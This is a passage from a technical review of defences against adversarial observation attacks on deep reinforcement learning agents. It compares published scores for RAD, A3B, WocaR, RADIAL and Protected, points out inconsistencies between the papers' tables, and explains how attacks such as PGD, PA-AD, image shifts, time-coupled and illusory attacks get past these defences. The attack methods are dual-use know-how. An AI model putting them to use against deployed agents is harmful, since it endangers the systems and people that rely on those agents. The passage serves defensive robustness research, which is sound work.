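The argument that earlier defences resist attacks but collapse when one succeeds is based largely on a small experiment by Belaire and colleagues, which used the Strategically Timed attack in the highway environment. Without an attack, every agent reportedly scores about 22. The table gives the full results, starting with the agent whose actions the attacker changed least often.

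| Defence | Score under attack | Share of attempts that changed the action | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 4.16 | 5% | 6 |
| RAD-PPO | 18 | 10% | 7 |
| WocaR | 6.63 | 12% | 6 |
| RAD-DRN | 9.9 | 40% | 6 |
| RAD-CHT | 20.1 | 60% | 8 |

WocaR and RAD-PPO offer a cleaner comparison than the two extremes, RADIAL and RAD-CHT, because the attacker changed their actions at similar rates: 12% of attempts for WocaR and 10% for RAD-PPO. RAD-PPO still scored nearly three times as much. This could be because it drives in safer places, or because PPO agents cope better than DQN agents on this road, as they do under the worst-case policy.

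The reported numbers of attempts must be averages over several episodes, because six attempts can't produce a success rate of 5% when even one success would be 17%. The paper describes the data only as "an example set" and gives no number of episodes. With one episode per agent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would extend from 0% to 46% for zero successes in six attempts, and from 24% to 91% for five in eight. These intervals overlap, so such a test could not establish that the attacker changes RAD-CHT's actions more often than RADIAL's. With 500 episodes per agent, the rates would be precise.

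As an earlier section showed, RADIAL's row makes sense only if the disturbed episodes averaged about −37. But under the worst-case policy, which attacks throughout the drive, RADIAL scored 2.42 with a standard deviation of only 1.3, so episodes that bad should be rare. Running more episodes would not resolve this conflict. RADIAL's score without an attack also differs, at 22 in this experiment and 28.55 in the main results. The experiment may have counted only some of the attacker's interventions. It is plausible that a safe position limits the harm of a wrong action, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

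### The same scores under different labels

Measuring how much A3B improves on RAD requires comparing scores from both papers, because the later paper reuses many of the earlier one's results, a common practice that saves a lot of computation. The comparison is valid only if the conditions are the same, and here the labels indicate that they differ.

All nine PGD averages for RADIAL, WocaR and RAD-PPO on the three robots tested in both papers are identical, as are their standard deviations. Yet Belaire and colleagues give the attack budget as 5/255, or about 0.02, in the first paper and as 0.1, five times as much, in the later one. The PGD scores on the highway task are also the same, although the first paper's budget there was 3/255. An agent tested with such different budgets would not produce the same average and standard deviation to the last digit.

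The later paper also relabels the worst-case policy, a learned attacker, as MAD. RADIAL's 2.42 ± 1.3 on the highway and RAD-DRN's 29,090 ± 440 in RoadRunner are listed under the learned attacker in the earlier paper and under MAD in the later one. Most likely, the column heading was written for the robot tasks, where both papers did use MAD, and nobody changed it for the other tasks. The later paper's text still describes one of its two simple attacks as a reward-minimising policy, which matches the worst-case policy much better than it matches MAD.

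The comparison depends on which attacks the new agents faced. If A3B faced PGD at ε = 0.1 while the older scores come from ε = 5/255 (about 0.02), the comparison understates A3B's lead. If every agent faced 5/255, the lead is as reported, but nobody has shown that A3B withstands the larger budget. On RoadRunner, this could change which defence looks stronger. CAR-DQN, which Li and colleagues built to reduce the maximum Bellman error, has published scores of 49,700 without an attack and 43,286 under PGD at ε = 0.02. A3B has 44,290 and 42,645. At equal budgets CAR-DQN is ahead on both scores, but if A3B faced a budget five times as large, its result under attack is more impressive.

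Some baselines changed between the papers, and not always in a way that a fresh run would explain:

| Agent and condition | RAD paper | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper, no attack | 2,741 ± 104 | 4,128 ± 56 |
| PPO, Walker2d, no attack | 3,635 ± 12 | 5,002 ± 20 |
| PPO, Walker2d, MAD | 680 ± 1,570 | 680 ± 1,570 |
| WocaR, HalfCheetah, no attack | 3,993 ± 152 | 5,220 ± 112 |
| WocaR, HalfCheetah, MAD | 3,530 ± 458 | 3,530 ± 458 |
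| PPO, highway, no attack | 22.8 ± 5.42 | 24.8 ± 5.42 |
| PPO, roundabout, PGD | 9.09 ± 1.35 | 3.92 ± 1.35 |

The first row looks like a new and better-trained agent, and it changes the conclusion about how the defence affects return on Hopper. RAD-PPO's 3,473 suggests that the defence helps when compared with 2,741, but it is 16% lower than 4,128. Zhang and colleagues' undefended agent falls between the two baselines, at 3,167.

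For WocaR on HalfCheetah, the later paper reports a new score without an attack but keeps the old score under MAD. WocaR therefore appears to lose 1,690 points to the attack instead of 463. If the two scores come from different agents, the 1,690-point difference is not a value gap for either. In the last two rows, the average differs between the papers but the spread is identical, which suggests a copying error in one of them. The discrepancy is large for the roundabout, where PGD lowers the undefended PPO agent's score by 12% in the RAD paper and 62% in the later one.

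For the Atari games, the later paper uses RAD-DRN to represent RAD, although RAD-PPO had done better. Belaire and colleagues say they used DQN versions of every method there, which is a reasonable rule, but it makes the progress since 2024 look greater than it was. Under the attack with the disputed label, A3B leads RAD-DRN by 11,911 points in RoadRunner and RAD-PPO by 7,041. In BankHeist, A3B scores 1,230, above RAD-DRN's 1,170 but below the 1,301 that RAD-PPO had already reached.

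### Protected, with and without adaptation

Protected, the method that chooses among several policies from episode to episode, raises a different problem of comparison, because its score depends on how long it has had to adapt. Belaire and colleagues report these returns on HalfCheetah:

| Agent | No attack | MAD, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, full adaptation | 7,095 | 4,792 |
| Protected, ten episodes | 5,722 | 5,296 or 4,551 |
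| Protected, no adaptation | 4,777 | 4,551 or 3,997 |
| A3B | 5,538 | 4,986 |

Two cells have two values because the paper's tables disagree. The main comparison lists 4,551 ± 843 as the score without adaptation, but a later test with larger budgets lists it as the score after ten episodes of adaptation. The main comparison also lists 3,997 ± 285 as a PGD result, while the appendix lists it as a MAD result. A3B beats the unadapted Protected whichever value is right. After ten episodes, Protected is either 310 points ahead of A3B or 435 behind, so the claim that a little adaptation is enough to overtake A3B on this robot depends on which table is wrong.

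Full adaptation adds 2,318 points without an attack and at most 795 under MAD. Belaire and colleagues attribute Protected's high score without an attack to adaptation during deployment. But adaptation only chooses among existing policies, so at least one of them must have been able to score about 7,095 from the start. The undefended PPO agent in the same table scores well below that, at 5,794. Either Protected's training produced an unusually good policy, or the PPO baseline is weak.

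### A stricter test

Testing an agent against one attacker measures its robustness only to that attacker, which can be misleading. Andam and colleagues trained six defended agents and attacked each with 432 versions of PA-AD, an attacker that learns which action to induce. The versions differed only in training settings such as the learning rate. The most damaging 5% of settings, about 22 per agent, overlapped little between agents. A setting tuned to break one defence may therefore be harmless against another, which will then look robust only because the attacker was poorly tuned for it.

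Testing more attackers helps, but the benefit grows slowly. A random sample of 30 settings would include none of the most damaging 5% about one time in five. Andam and colleagues compared random samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings of another learned attack, Robust Sarsa, with their full grid. None of the samples contained a stronger attack than the grid.

Their own protocol tests each defence on each task against 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 of PA-AD, 600 of SA-RL and 432 of Robust Sarsa. Every attacker plays 1,000 episodes, and the defence is judged by its lowest score against any attacker. Averaging over attackers can rank the wrong agent first. In one comparison of five agents, both the mean and the median favoured an agent whose score some attackers reduced to almost nothing over one that no attacker could break.

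The minimum is a strict standard, so they also report the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. On Walker2d, their method Advis beats SA regularisation when the average covers the worst 2% of attackers, but does worse when it covers the worst 5%. Which method is better depends on how likely a real attacker is to find the rare setting that works.

Both groups report results for RADIAL, and comparing them gives an idea of how much the protocol matters. Belaire and colleagues tested it against the MAD attack, while Andam and colleagues report its lowest score against any of their 2,328 attackers.

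| Task | MAD test: ε | No attack | Under MAD | Strict test: ε | No attack | Worst attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.15 | 3,737 | 2,401 | 0.075 | 3,487 | 859 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 5,251 | 3,895 | 0.05 | 3,114 | 543 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,724 | 4,008 | 0.15 | 4,054 | 4,028 |

Against stronger attackers with half the budget, RADIAL's score on Hopper is about a third of its score under MAD. On Walker2d, against stronger attackers with a third of the budget, it is about a seventh. The attackers don't account for the whole difference, because the two groups trained separate agents with different code, and the Walker2d agents differ a lot even without an attack. On HalfCheetah, the stricter test did not lower the score. Still, RAD-PPO's 2,783 on Hopper comes from the same kind of test as RADIAL's 2,401, and it may be just as far from the worst case.

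The strict protocol also has limits. The score for each attacker is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. If an agent fell over in one episode out of five, its score could leave out every fall. Both groups of experiments also choose which agent to report by its performance against the full set of attackers, so every published score is the best that several candidates achieved on that test. This favours methods for which the researchers tried more settings.

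Andam and colleagues report that the attacks alone take 1,382 hours of processor time for one defence on one task, and they covered only three robots. Nobody has shown that a similar search would be feasible for attackers that have to work on images.

Shared code is another reason to want independent tests. Andam and colleagues found that robust-training programs tend to build on one another, and that a mistake in the original code for SA regularisation passed into all its successors. The mistake affects a noisy gradient search for the worst perturbation. Belaire and colleagues built their robot experiments on WocaR's program, which is one of these successors, so their scores could be affected if they used that search. Andam and colleagues' new library, advrl, rewrites the main attacks and defences from scratch. Both advrl and RoAd-RL, a library from Mohan and colleagues, make it easier to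 test different defences under the same conditions.

Neither of the strict evaluations includes scores for RAD, A2B or A3B. The first omits the belief-based defence because Andam and colleagues could not get its training to converge. The second compares eight methods, all based on SA regularisation, RADIAL or WocaR. The later paper by Belaire and colleagues is not a replication of RAD, since two of its three authors also wrote the first RAD paper and most of its RAD scores are taken from that paper.

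Andam and colleagues' RaC-SA, a constrained method that maximises return while limiting an upper bound on the value gap, is the closest thing to an outside test of the underlying idea. On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.15, it earned 4,983 without an attack and 4,802 against the most damaging of the 2,328 attackers. On Hopper at ε = 0.075, it earned 2,276 and 1,074, and its score under attack was slightly lower than that of plain SA regularisation. Limiting the value gap can therefore work very well under a demanding test, though not on every robot. However, RaC-SA controls the gap by keeping the agent's actions steady, so its results are only weak evidence of whether CCER or the belief-based error would do as well.

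## Where do the defences fail against the attacks they were built for?

Regret-based defences perform worse than older ones on some tasks, even under the bounded observation attacks they were designed to resist. Several of these failures occur because RAD and the belief-based defences minimise CCER and C-ACoE, which both add up differences in immediate reward. These measures work poorly when rewards are rare or when the harm comes later. Other failures come from excessive caution, estimates based on a few random samples, and assumptions about the attacker's goals.

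### Sparse rewards

In Pong, RAD-DRN, the DQN version of RAD, scores the maximum of 21 without an attack, but Belaire and colleagues report a score of 14 under both the learned attacker and PGD. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's in a game played to 21, so 14 is equivalent to winning 21 to 7. WocaR scored 18.7 under the learned attacker and 20.0 under PGD. RADIAL scored 11 under the learned attacker, lower than RAD-DRN, but its score did not drop under PGD.

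Belaire and colleagues attribute RAD-DRN's low score in Pong to the game's sparse rewards, which leave the regret network with little to learn from. But that would suggest an even lower score, because RAD-DRN would have to choose between an ordinary DQN's action and a more or less arbitrary one, and an undefended DQN lost every point under both attacks. RAD-DRN must therefore have got much of its robustness from something outside the definition of CCER. Rewards are also sparse in Freeway, where the agent earns a point only when it gets a chicken across a road, yet RAD-DRN scored 30.0 and 27.7 there, compared with WocaR's 19.8 and 28.1. Freeway may be more forgiving, since moving forward is usually the right action.

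RAD-PPO scored 20.1 and 20.8 in Pong, better than WocaR under both attacks. This may be because Belaire and colleagues added a DQN to estimate the minimum reward in the neighbourhood. A DQN normally learns the discounted sum of future rewards. If this one did too, RAD-PPO would have received a signal long before each point was won or lost, and the regret would no longer have been sparse. This is a guess, because the paper describes the network's output only as a minimum reward.

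The belief-based defence A3B raises the same puzzle. Belaire and colleagues report that its DQN version scored 20.8 and 21.0 in Pong, although it also relies on immediate rewards. When the estimated error is zero for every action, this version picks the same action as an ordinary DQN. Replacing the estimated rewards with zeros would show whether the error term makes the agent robust.

### Harm that arrives one step late

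A more serious problem can occur even when rewards are frequent. The following example does not come from either of Belaire and colleagues' papers. A car observes a clear road and can go or wait. Neither action earns anything immediately. One step later, waiting earns 8 in either case, while going earns 10 if the road was clear and −100 if the attacker had hidden another car. The episode then ends. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

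| Action | Value, clear road | Value, car ahead | Value gap | CCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 9 | −90 | 99 | 0 |
| Wait | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |

At the first step, going earns 0 whether or not there is a car, so the step regret is 0. CCER then treats the observation as true and continues from a safe crossing, where the reward is 10. A wreck looks nothing like a safe crossing, so it lies outside that state's neighbourhood. The calculation therefore leaves out the collision, and the second step adds no regret either.

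RAD's combined objective, V − β · CCER, is therefore 9 for going and 7.2 for waiting at every value of the caution weight β, so it always favours going. If the objective used the exact value gap instead of CCER, going would score 9 − 99β, and the agent would wait whenever β was above about 0.018. It would also wait under maximin, or if it maximised expected return and the chance of a hidden car was above 1.8%.

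If the simulator instead gives the reward at the moment the car acts, 9 or −90 for going and 7.2 for waiting, the CCER of going rises from 0 to 99 and every other value in the table stays the same. RAD's choice can therefore depend on when the simulator gives a reward, even though the timing doesn't change the return.

C-ACoE has the same problem. If the agent believes there is a 10% chance of a hidden car, the value gap averaged over that belief is 9.9. The first step again contributes nothing, because the immediate reward is 0 in both states. C-ACoE does account for a possible wreck at the next step, but the agent would then observe the wreck and believe it was in one. The reward at the observed state and the average reward over the belief would both be −100, so the difference would be zero.

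All of the harm therefore falls into the part of the error that C-ACoE omits, although the agent could remove it completely by waiting.

Simulated robots may often face this kind of harm. A bad motor command may barely change a robot's speed at first but make it fall many steps later. In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the fall ends the episode, and most of the loss is the reward the robot would have earned afterwards.

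A natural remedy is to compare long-term values instead of immediate rewards:

Q(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of Q(s, a)

This difference equals 99 for going and 0 for waiting. CARRL, the older maximin defence, chooses actions by the second term, so it would also wait. Adding up the difference at every step would count the same loss many times, because each Q-value already includes later rewards. Q-values learned without an attacker also leave out further attacks, which is why WocaR trains a separate worst-case critic.

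### Attackers that plan ahead

PA-AD learns which actions to induce over a whole episode, so it can exploit delayed harm. Belaire and colleagues trained a PA-AD attacker for 500 episodes against each finished agent and report these average returns:

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, PPO | −388 | 427 | 167 | −121 |
| RADIAL | 3,441 | 3,703 | 2,288 | 2,567 |
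| WocaR | 4,148 | 3,895 | 2,387 | 2,779 |
| RAD | 4,233 | 3,864 | 2,403 | 2,756 |
| A2B | 4,393 | 3,997 | 2,441 | 2,821 |
| A3B | 4,478 | 4,931 | 2,580 | 3,205 |
| Protected, full adaptation | 4,411 | 5,803 | 2,896 | 4,312 |

RAD has no clear advantage over WocaR. It scores slightly higher on HalfCheetah and Hopper and slightly lower on Walker2d and Ant. The largest difference is 85 points, on HalfCheetah. On the other three tasks, the differences are much smaller than the standard deviations.

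Under attack, RAD keeps 96% of its unattacked return on HalfCheetah, 81% on Walker2d, 69% on Hopper and 58% on Ant. HalfCheetah is the only one of the four tasks in which a fall doesn't end the episode, so these figures fit the idea that RAD handles delayed harm badly. But A3B, like RAD, adds up immediate differences, and it keeps more of its return on Walker2d (92%) than on HalfCheetah (81%), so delayed harm can't be the only explanation.

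A3B improves on RAD by 1,067 points on Walker2d, 449 on Ant, 245 on HalfCheetah and 177 on Hopper. The simpler belief rule, A2B, gains at most 160 points. Even with A3B, the attack removes 43% of the agent's return on Ant and 31% on Hopper.

Protected's lead of 1,107 points over A3B on Ant comes entirely from adapting between episodes. Under the simpler Maximal Action Difference (MAD) attack on Ant, however, Protected scores 4,264 without adapting and A3B scores 4,071, so the policies on Protected's list may be more robust to that attack from the start. With full adaptation, Protected also beats A3B under PA-AD on Walker2d and Hopper.

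The returns under PA-AD are probably higher than the true worst case. PA-AD plans ahead and MAD does not, yet MAD reduced WocaR's return more on two tasks. On Hopper, WocaR scored 2,387 under PA-AD and 1,510 under MAD. At least some of the PA-AD attackers must have been far from optimal, unless they had a smaller budget than the MAD attackers. The table of results does not give the budgets.

A defence's lowest score under MAD, PGD or PA-AD is more informative than its score under PA-AD alone. On this measure, RAD beats WocaR by 893 points on Hopper and 547 on HalfCheetah, and loses by 31 on Walker2d and 23 on Ant. RAD's advantage on Hopper and HalfCheetah therefore comes from better resistance to attacks that don't plan ahead.

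Training attackers with many different settings, as Andam and colleagues did, would give a better estimate of the worst case. Certification would avoid the need for a well-trained attacker altogether, but the available guarantees don't fit this threat model. The method that Li and colleagues developed adds random noise of size σ to the agent's observation and assumes that the attacker alters only the first one. For a total perturbation of ε, they limit how different the distributions of the attacked and unattacked observations can be:

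total variation distance ≤ 2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At ε = σ the limit is 0.38. An attacker with a new budget of σ at each step would have used a total of 10σ after ten steps, and the limit would be above 0.999999. A distance of 1 allows any outcome, so the guarantee would be practically worthless long before the end of a 1,000-step episode.

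### Robust because it earns so little

RAD-CHT, the version of RAD trained against several levels of attacker, shows how a small value gap can hide a poor policy. The intersection task, intersection-v0, has the clearest example. Belaire and colleagues report these scores:

| Defence | No attack | Learned attacker | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, DQN | 9.9 | 1.31 | 8.61 |
| CARRL | 8.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
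| WocaR | 10.0 | 9.47 | 3.26 |
| RAD-DRN | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.68 |
| RAD-PPO | 9.85 | 9.71 | 9.62 |
| RAD-CHT | 4.52 | 4.50 | 4.67 |

The learned attacker lowers RAD-CHT's score by only 0.02 points, and PGD appears to raise it slightly. By the value gap, RAD-CHT is one of the most robust agents in the table. But it scores less than half as much as the other RAD agents in every column, and its score without an attack is lower than CARRL's lowest score under attack.

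Belaire and colleagues report this result only in an appendix and don't explain it. One possible cause is that RAD-CHT's published objective has no term for return, so an agent can satisfy it by choosing actions that earn little everywhere. Its score changes so little under attack that its behaviour may hardly depend on what it observes. But RAD-CHT did well on the other three driving tasks, so training may just have failed on this one.

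The loss on Ant is less extreme. Without an attack, RAD scores 4,780, compared with 5,620 for an undefended PPO agent and 5,421 for WocaR. That is 641 points below WocaR, and under attack RAD scores 127 higher than WocaR against MAD, 83 lower against PGD and 23 lower against PA-AD. There is little reason to choose RAD over WocaR for this robot. A3B largely removes the problem, scoring 5,580 without an attack.

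Too much caution can also reduce an agent's guaranteed return under attack. Li and colleagues trained agents to achieve a high average return with little variation, then calculated lower bounds on their performance under attack. The tasks included landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart. Some risk aversion generally raised the bounds, especially for larger attack budgets, but too much lowered them because the policies were too conservative. They did not test regret-based defences, but the result suggests that a larger caution weight may not always make an agent safer.

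A simple safeguard is to check an agent's return without an attack before testing its robustness. When choosing settings for each defence, Andam and colleagues discarded agents that did badly on this check and tested the rest against learned attackers. This check would have rejected RAD-CHT's intersection agent before any robustness test.

RAD-CHT's memory use grows with every level and kept it out of the Atari experiments. At level 5, it needs eight earlier networks (four agents and four attackers) in addition to the two that are still learning. Sampling one earlier attacker with the same Poisson weights would estimate the average regret with much less memory but more noise.

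### A few samples in a large neighbourhood

RAD and A3B both sample about ten random neighbours of each observation to estimate what an attacker could do. Random sampling finds only a small part of the worst case when an observation has many features.

Suppose the reward changes linearly with d features, all equally important. An attacker moves every feature by the full budget in the harmful direction. A random neighbour moves some features in the harmful direction and others in the opposite one, so most of the changes cancel out. The typical size of the remaining change, as a fraction of the worst case, is

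1 / √(3d)

The worst of ten samples is on average about 1.54 times this large. HalfCheetah has 17 features, so the worst of ten samples reaches about 22% of the worst possible loss. An Atari agent typically receives frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 features, so the worst of ten samples reaches about 1%. Even with a thousand samples, the figure would be only about 2%.

The published tests of sample size can't show that 10 samples are enough, because the increases they tried were too small. Belaire and colleagues chose 10 after trying up to 20, and their later tests on HalfCheetah also found no benefit from 20. In the linear example, going from 10 samples to 20 raises the share found only from 22% to 26%.

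A3B has a further problem because it averages over neighbours instead of taking the minimum. If the reward changes linearly across the neighbourhood, every neighbour with a lower reward has a counterpart on the opposite side whose reward is higher by the same amount. These differences cancel in a plain average, so the expected step error is zero. Weighting the neighbours by how much the agent's behaviour changes does little to prevent this, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the change is about the same in opposite directions for small perturbations.

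The error term therefore responds mainly to sudden or one-sided changes in reward, such as a collision that happens only if the other car is closer than it looks. Designers may care most about this kind of danger. On the robots, where reward usually changes smoothly with speed, the term may measure very little. A3B still does well there, which makes it more important to test the same training setup without the term.

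A gradient search would find harmful neighbours much more efficiently than random sampling. Alternatively, convex relaxation, which WocaR and several other defences use, could give a lower bound on the estimated reward over the whole neighbourhood. A3B already runs a 50-step gradient search from each neighbour, so ten neighbours require 500 steps per observation. But it uses these searches to find the false observation an attacker would have shown, and still samples the candidate true states at random.

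### Rewards the agent has never received

Even a perfect search would depend on the network that estimates rewards in neighbouring states, and this network is likely to be least accurate where accuracy matters most. A smooth network trained on many safe states will usually predict a similar reward for a nearby state, even if the true reward there drops sharply. The agent also collects fewer examples of collisions as it learns to avoid them, so the network may gradually lose its ability to predict how much they reduce the reward. This would lower the estimated regret of driving too close. Keeping a separate store of rare accidents might prevent this.

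For some tasks, the trainer could obtain the true rewards by placing the simulator in each neighbouring state and trying the action. This would be practical for a simple driving simulator, where a state is a list of positions and speeds. With ten neighbours per state and the 200,000 training frames that Belaire and colleagues found sufficient for their robots, it would take 2 million extra simulator steps. They cite the same number for PA-ATLA on HalfCheetah, so RAD would no longer need fewer steps than PA-ATLA. The trainer couldn't do this with real robots or most image-based tasks.

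### A wrong guess about the attacker

A3B assumes that the attacker tries to change the agent's behaviour as much as possible, as measured by the divergence. MAD is designed to do this, so a high score under MAD comes from a test that favours the rule. PA-AD is instead designed to reduce the agent's total return.

When the attacker changes from MAD to PA-AD, A3B's lead over RAD shrinks from 587 to 177 points on Hopper and from 746 to 245 on HalfCheetah. The lead changes by only 36 points on Walker2d and 25 on Ant. The wrong assumption may therefore reduce A3B's advantage on some tasks, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

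An attacker designed against the belief rule would look for harmful perturbations that the rule considers unlikely and that therefore received too little weight in training. For instance, it could show the agent a false observation that changes its steering only slightly but still causes a collision, even when a different observation would change the steering much more.

A2B is probably more vulnerable to this than A3B. Its weights grow exponentially with the divergence, so a state with a divergence of 5 gets 148 times the weight of one where the agent would behave as it does now. An attacker could concentrate on these low-weight states. A3B's nearly even weights keep every candidate state in the calculation, but they also mean A3B gains little from a correct guess about the attacker.

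There appears to be no published test of an attacker designed against the rule. Belaire and colleagues used MAD, PGD, PA-AD and two selectively timed attacks, and they describe none of these as designed that way. They leave more complex measures of an attack's strength to future work.

SA-RL would be a good starting point for a test because it learns to reduce the victim's return without favouring large changes in behaviour. Adding a penalty for perturbations that A3B rates as likely would steer it towards those the rule misses. The library by Andam and colleagues includes SA-RL but not RAD, A2B or A3B.

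## Do the defences hold against attacks they were not built for?

Belaire and colleagues designed RAD and A3B for an attacker who tries to lower the agent's reward by making small changes to its observations. Other attackers may make large changes, pursue a different goal, or enter the environment as another player. Researchers have hardly tested regret-based defences against any of these. Most of the evidence comes from agents with other defences, such as SA regularisation, RADIAL and WocaR, and may not apply to regret-based ones.

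### Changes too large for the budget

Shifting an image by a pixel or two makes little difference to a person, but it can change some pixel values by up to 85 times the perturbation radius used to train RAD.

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested shifts, rotations, blur, altered brightness, compression artefacts and other visual changes in five Atari games. The attacker applies the same change to every frame and doesn't need access to the agent's network. In Pong, a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible. In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees left the agent with 2 points. But the size of each change differs between games, so the attacker may need some trial and error.

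Korkmaz also measured how different the altered frames would look to a person, using a score based on the internal activations of an image-recognition network. In Pong, a standard gradient-based attack scored 0.61, while the shift scored 0.25 and a slight change of perspective 0.014. In BankHeist, however, blur scored higher than the gradient-based attack. Overall, the results show that a limit on how much each pixel can change is a poor proxy for what people notice.

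According to Korkmaz, adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of these changes. Li and colleagues identify the defences tested as SA regularisation and RADIAL. One possible reason is that training an agent to behave the same way under tiny changes teaches the network nothing about larger ones, and may use up capacity that would have helped with them. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) also reports that adversarial training limits generalisation, but it cites Korkmaz's work for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

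Regret-based defences have had one partial test of this kind. Belaire and colleagues trained an attacker for Atari games that shifts the whole image, and RAD-PPO kept most of its score against it. However, the attacker acted only on every fifth frame, whereas Korkmaz altered every frame. There appears to be no published test of RAD or A3B against rotation, blur or changes in brightness.

### Altered scenes

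An attacker can also change the environment itself. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied this in Overcooked, a cooking game, with one agent controlling both cooks. Before the game starts, the attacker may make up to three changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The agent sees the altered kitchen correctly but has rarely or never seen one like it before.

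The attack uses the network's gradients to estimate which objects would most reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions. Wang and Liu's proposed defence, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), first trains the agent to imitate its own earlier behaviour in the altered kitchen, then continues with reinforcement learning. The imitation step is there because an agent that gets no reward in the altered kitchen has nothing to learn from. The table shows average scores in two of the six kitchens.

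| Training | Coordination Ring, no attack | Coordination Ring, attack | Matrix, no attack | Matrix, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 341.8 | 36.8 | 320.6 | 10.8 |
| RADIAL | 273.6 | 103.1 | 202.2 | 14.7 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 311.7 | 221.1 | 330.9 | 106.1 |
| BAT with self-play | 372.8 | 197.2 | 335.9 | 107.6 |

RADIAL scored higher than self-play under attack in five of the six kitchens, but lower in all six without an attack. It had little chance of doing well, because it was trained to resist input changes of at most 1/255, and a new onion on a counter presumably changes an input from 0 to 1. Training in varied kitchens accounts for most of BAT's improvement in two of the kitchens.

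Wang and Liu did not test a regret-based defence. RAD would probably help little here, since the agent's observations are accurate and there is no hidden state for its regret term to guard against. Methods that search for high-regret training levels are a better match. An adversary like PAIRED's could place the objects, and it would be rewarded only for kitchens in which a second agent still cooks well.

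### Errors that persist

Under the usual budget, a sensor reading can be far too high at one step and far too low at the next. Real disturbances, such as wind, tend to change more slowly. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second limit to capture this. If p_t is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄

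They usually set ε̄ to ε/5, so with ε = 0.15 an attacker needs ten steps to move a reading from one extreme to the other.

Time-coupled attacks must meet the limit on ordinary attacks as well as a second limit, so the strongest ordinary attacker must do at least as much damage as the strongest time-coupled one. But Liang and colleagues report that a WocaR agent that kept its balance under the ordinary attack tended to fall to one side under the time-coupled attack. They suggest that the second limit makes strong attacks easier to find because it leaves the attacker fewer options to search. If so, the ordinary attackers had missed attacks that were available to them, and the earlier scores overstated robustness.

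Liang and colleagues' defence, GRAD, keeps a growing population of agents and attackers. Each new agent trains against a mixture of the existing attackers, and each new attacker trains against a mixture of the existing agents. They prove that this process approaches an equilibrium for tasks with a fixed list of actions and a limited number of steps. The proof does not cover their experiments, which used five simulated robots with continuous commands.

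Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study agents that must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. In their version, the limit on each change grows over time:

ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α · ‖p_{t−1}‖

The limit never shrinks, and once it passes 2ε it no longer restricts the attacker, so the attack is no longer effectively time-coupled. If α were 0.1 and the attacker used its full budget at every step, the limit would pass 2ε in at most 20 steps.

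In one task, the attack raised an undefended agent's safety cost from 8 to 75. Under the same attack, the cost was 25 for an agent trained against a cost-maximising attacker and 4 for TCRL. On all four tasks, TCRL earned more reward under this attack than without it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its cautious policy. A simpler explanation is that the attacker, which was also meant to lower the reward, was bad at this.

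*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another time-correlated attack, which still lowered the reward of agents with SA regularisation and of agents with a game-theoretic defence.

None of these three papers appears to include RAD or A3B. Both defences may be vulnerable, because CCER treats each next observation as true and so doesn't account for an attacker who gradually pushes the agent off course. When errors persist, an agent with memory can use past errors to narrow down the current one. If the agent in the example above knew the previous error in a reading, the range of possible errors would shrink from 0.30 to 0.06. RAD and A3B can't do this, because they act on the current observation alone.

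### Attacks that look normal

Some defences look for signs that observations have been tampered with. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes attacks that leave no statistical trace, even when the budget is large.

The earlier example in which an attacker can swap the observations of states A and B shows how this is possible. If the two states are equally likely and the attacker always swaps the observations, an agent that trusts them fails every time but still observes A and B equally often. The attack would therefore show up in the agent's rewards but not in its observations.

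Staying hidden can limit the damage an attacker does. Suppose the true state is A 90% of the time and B the rest. If the attacker swapped every observation, the agent would see B 90% of the time, which a detector would soon notice. To keep the usual proportions, the attacker can show A whenever the true state is B, and B in one out of nine cases when the true state is A. The agent then fails only 20% of the time.

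RAD, A2B and A3B don't try to detect attacks, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding from them. A large attack budget is the greater danger, because these defences train only on small neighbourhoods. Protected, which chooses among policies by their returns, could still respond to an attack that was undetectable from the observations, provided the agent learned its true return after each episode. There appears to be no published test of any of these defences against illusory attacks.

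### Attacks with a different goal

An attacker may care more about controlling the victim's actions than about lowering its reward. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers both cases by giving the attacker its own reward, g(s, a, r), which can depend on the state, the victim's action and the victim's reward. To steer the victim, the attacker sets g to 1 when the victim's action matches a chosen target policy and to 0 otherwise. The attacker can then learn to steer a fixed victim with the same algorithms it would use to lower the victim's reward.

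A value gap based on reward can miss harm that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 by either of two routes, and a thief waits on one of them. An attacker who steers the robot towards the thief doesn't change the robot's reward, so the value gap is zero. If the two routes also earn the same reward at every step, CCER and C-ACoE are zero too.

Xu and colleagues' results include an attack whose harm doesn't show up in the reward, although they didn't present it that way. They attacked an agent trained on random noise with an attacker that tries to maximise the safety cost. In the Ball-Run task, the agent's safety cost rose from 0 to 141, while its reward rose from 1,120 to 1,244. Measured by reward, the value gap is −124, which would suggest that the attack helped the agent.

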